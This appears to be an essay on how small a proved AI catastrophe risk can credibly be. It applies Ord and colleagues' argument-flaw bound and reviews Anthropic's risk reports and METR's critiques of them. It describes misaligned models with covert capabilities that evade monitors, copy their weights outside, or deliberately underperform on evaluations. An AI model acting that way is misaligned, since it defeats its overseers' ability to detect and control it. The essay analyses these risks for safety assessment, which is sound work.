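A safety report estimates only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The second term remains even if the report proves that P(X|A) is zero. If the argument has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 percent, the second term is 0.001 · 0.01 = 10^-5. The next table shows how this term affects the total probability of catastrophe as proofs get stronger.

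| Proved bound on P(X given A) | Resulting bound on P(X) |
|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
| 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| 2^-40 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |

Improving the bound from 10^-3 to 10^-4 reduces the total almost tenfold, but improving it from 10^-6 to 2^-40 hardly changes the total. In their example, Ord and colleagues set both unknown probabilities at 0.1 percent, which raises a reported risk of one in a billion to just over one in a million.

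A 0.1 percent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

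They also divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model of the particular situation is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). If C is independent of the other two,

P(A) = P(T) · P(M|T) · P(C).

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is their example of a failed model. The designers understood the relevant physics but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about.

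The same division applies to the overseer's spot checks. A computer can verify the proof, which makes C almost certain. But M includes the assumptions that the coins are secret and that the judges' errors are rare enough not to change the output, and a proof checker cannot test either. If P(M|T) is 99 percent and the other two factors are 99.9 percent each, the argument is unsound with probability 1.2 percent. Errors in C also happen in this field. For example, the main theorem on prover-estimator debate was wrong until its revision in July 2026.

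An earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States, had a flawed safety argument. Some people worried that it might produce "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into more of it. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year, based on cosmic-ray collisions in space and the stars that have survived them. The analysis needed around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed.

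Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this kind of reasoning. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the universe is. They filled the gap with evidence about how planets formed and concluded that the risk was below 10^-12 per year.

Physicists published no odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned even smaller probabilities, below 10^-40, at a conference. For the total risk to be that low, the product of P(not A) and P(X|not A) would also have to be below 10^-40, and no field of science has an error rate low enough to support such a number.

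### How much a flaw matters

Critics of the bound can answer that a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. The Brookhaven analysis had a gap, but the collider was safe as far as anyone can tell. If P(X|not A) is one in a billion and the argument has a 0.1 percent chance of a flaw, the second term falls to 10^-12. Ord and colleagues accept that P(X|not A) could be low, but think that a very low value needs a separate argument. People have little idea how probable a disaster is once they discard the argument that was supposed to rule it out.

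The reply is stronger in physics than it would be for a misaligned AI system. A flaw in a safety report on particle collisions leads to disaster only if it happens to conceal a real danger, because nothing in a collision searches for the flaw. A capable model with harmful aims would search for the assumption that fails. If the model is well-behaved, though, the proof may contain a serious flaw that nobody ever exploits. So P(X|not A) depends heavily on how likely the model is to have harmful aims, a likelihood the proof was meant to make irrelevant.

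If P(X|A) is one in a billion, doubt about the argument raises the estimated risk, because almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that doubt could lower the estimate as easily as raise it, which is true when the estimate is moderate.

The most constructive reply is to add independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 0.1 percent chance of a flaw, and their flaws are independent, the probability that both are flawed is 10^-6. With a 1 percent chance of disaster when both fail, the second term falls from 10^-5 to 10^-8. If the arguments also have a 0.01 percent chance of sharing a false assumption, the term falls only to about 10^-6. Shared errors limit votes among models in the same way.

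In their safety analysis of the LHC, Giddings and Mangano use several arguments in this way. They first argue that several physical theories imply any tiny black hole would quickly evaporate. If that is wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth. If black holes are both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the combination much stronger than any single argument, but they did not think the safety report should be the final word.

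Some readers worry that the method would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. A related objection is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands a concession by naming an enormous but very improbable harm. It applies less to AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes, the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

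Some small probabilities are credible despite the bound. A lottery operator can justify odds of one in a hundred million because the draw is a simple physical process that people have observed many times. The overseer's coin tosses are similar, and most of the uncertainty is in the assumptions that connect them to a safe outcome.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and the reported figure of 10^-9 is right, and only a 10 percent chance that the corrected figure of 10^-6 is right, the overall probability is about 10^-7, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

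### How small is small enough

Tolerable probability depends on what would be lost. The simplest measure is the expected number of deaths, the probability of the event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For an event that would kill all eight billion people alive:

| Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 80,000 |
| 10^-6 | 8,000 |
| 10^-9 | 8 |
| 2^-40 | 0.007 |

A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone is equivalent in expectation to the certain death of 8,000 people, whereas the same risk of losing an empty test rig would be negligible. At 2^-40, the expected number of deaths is below 0.01. But if the argument for a 2^-40 bound leaves a remaining risk of 10^-5, the expected toll is 80,000, about eleven million times the figure implied by the bound alone.

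The acceptable probability of a failure depends heavily on how many people it would kill. Under the aviation target of 10^-9 per flight hour, a failure that kills 300 people causes 3 × 10^-7 expected deaths per hour. An event that would kill everyone would need a probability below 4 × 10^-17 per hour to cause no more expected deaths.

Ord and colleagues used the same calculation in reverse. They supposed that a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, and that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. Then P(X|not A) · P(not A) must be at most 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

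Expected deaths are probably a lower limit on how bad such a risk is, because they leave out future generations, and someone averse to very large losses would give the event more weight than the average implies. They also leave out benefits. A system that prevents more deaths than it risks could be worth deploying at a probability of 10^-6, but a safer version might provide most of the benefit a few months later. A system should therefore be compared with the available alternatives rather than held to one threshold for every technology.

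### Risk ratings in words

AI companies do not currently offer figures like 2^-40. Anthropic has published several detailed assessments of its own models, but it rates the risk in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, as "very low, but not fully negligible". The full report (Anthropic, 2025) based this rating on Claude Opus 4's capabilities, its behavior and the safeguards around it. In 2026, Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6, and excluded threats in which people's intentional harmful actions are central.

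Anthropic uses "negligible" in its everyday sense in these reports. It does not claim that the risk would shrink as some quantity grew, and the rating is best read as its experts' credence.

Anthropic later raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the website ai.rud.is. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. If the same evidence fits both ratings, the scale is too coarse for a reader to judge whether the expected harm is tolerable.

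Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks misalignment risk into eight main claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary, explains how they fit together. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about from two unknown kinds, one that would appear across a wide range of inputs ("pervasive") and one that would appear only on specific inputs ("context-dependent"). For each kind, the risk is roughly the product of the probability of the misalignment, the harm it would lead to, and the probability that the safeguards fail.

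Most of the factors have a verbal rating, such as "low" or "somewhat low", so readers can get very different results when they multiply them. If one reader takes "low" to mean 10 percent and another 1 percent, the product of three low probabilities is one in a thousand for the first and one in a million for the second.

Anthropic supports its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four claims that it words more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, the training process, and the company's alignment tests. Weaker arguments can support a stronger conclusion if they fail independently. But according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, many of the arguments depend on one claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert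 capabilities. Covert capabilities are abilities to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to evaluate and limit a model's behavior.

An example with invented numbers shows why this claim is important. If each of four independent lines of evidence would miss severe misalignment 20 percent of the time, all four would miss it 0.16 percent of the time. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the model can hide from all four, the probability that they all miss it rises to about 2.2 percent. More evidence of the same kinds could reduce the 0.16 percent but not the 2 percent.

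The argument about safeguards has a similar limit because it depends on repeated attempts. For reversible threats inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try several times, that monitors could see many of these attempts and would detect at least one, and that staff could then respond. A one-shot failure involves no repetition, so Anthropic argues separately about irreversible threats, such as a model copying its own weights to outside computers, and judges that safeguards are likely to prevent the harm.

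### What outside reviewers accepted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed most of these reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. METR (2026) also agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is relevant to frequent failures but provides little evidence about a failure that would happen only once.

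Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered risks besides sabotage, including AI systems that automate research and development, and rated the risk from such systems "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this rating. The company's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

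In October 2026, METR published its review of the August rating for misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

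This last doubt is the most serious under the formula above, because a method that would give the same reassuring result for a dangerous model provides almost no evidence that the present model is safe. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process.

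### Limited capabilities as a bound on the adversary

An argument that an AI system is safe because its capabilities are limited has the same form as an argument that a cipher is secure. Cryptographers claim only that attackers cannot do enough computation to break the cipher, whatever their intentions. Likewise, METR could agree that the risk was low without being sure that the models were aligned. This is a sound strategy for a single system, and it avoids the difficult question of what the system's goals are.

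A reader can recalculate a concrete security bound for an attacker with different resources, but nobody has a formula that connects a misaligned model's measured abilities to the probability that it succeeds in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's assessors examine specific abilities instead. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has separate sections on opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

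Evaluators also measure these abilities by observing a model that may have a reason to hide them. If the model deliberately underperforms, the estimated budget could be too low, whereas the number of keys in a cipher stays the same whatever an attacker hides.

The margin can also disappear quickly. Part of Anthropic's case is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe. If a plan has ten steps and the model completes each with probability 50 percent, the plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per step it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent. Developers are working to raise this kind of reliability because it makes models more useful. They have no setting comparable to key length that they could increase to restore the margin when a new model is more capable.

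In 2024, AISI argued that capability evaluations were enough while models lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, but that much more capable models might require other kinds of argument. In September 2026, Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra thought it was hard to bound the risk confidently even over a period of months.

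The margin may already be narrow for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Other researchers cannot easily check this judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.
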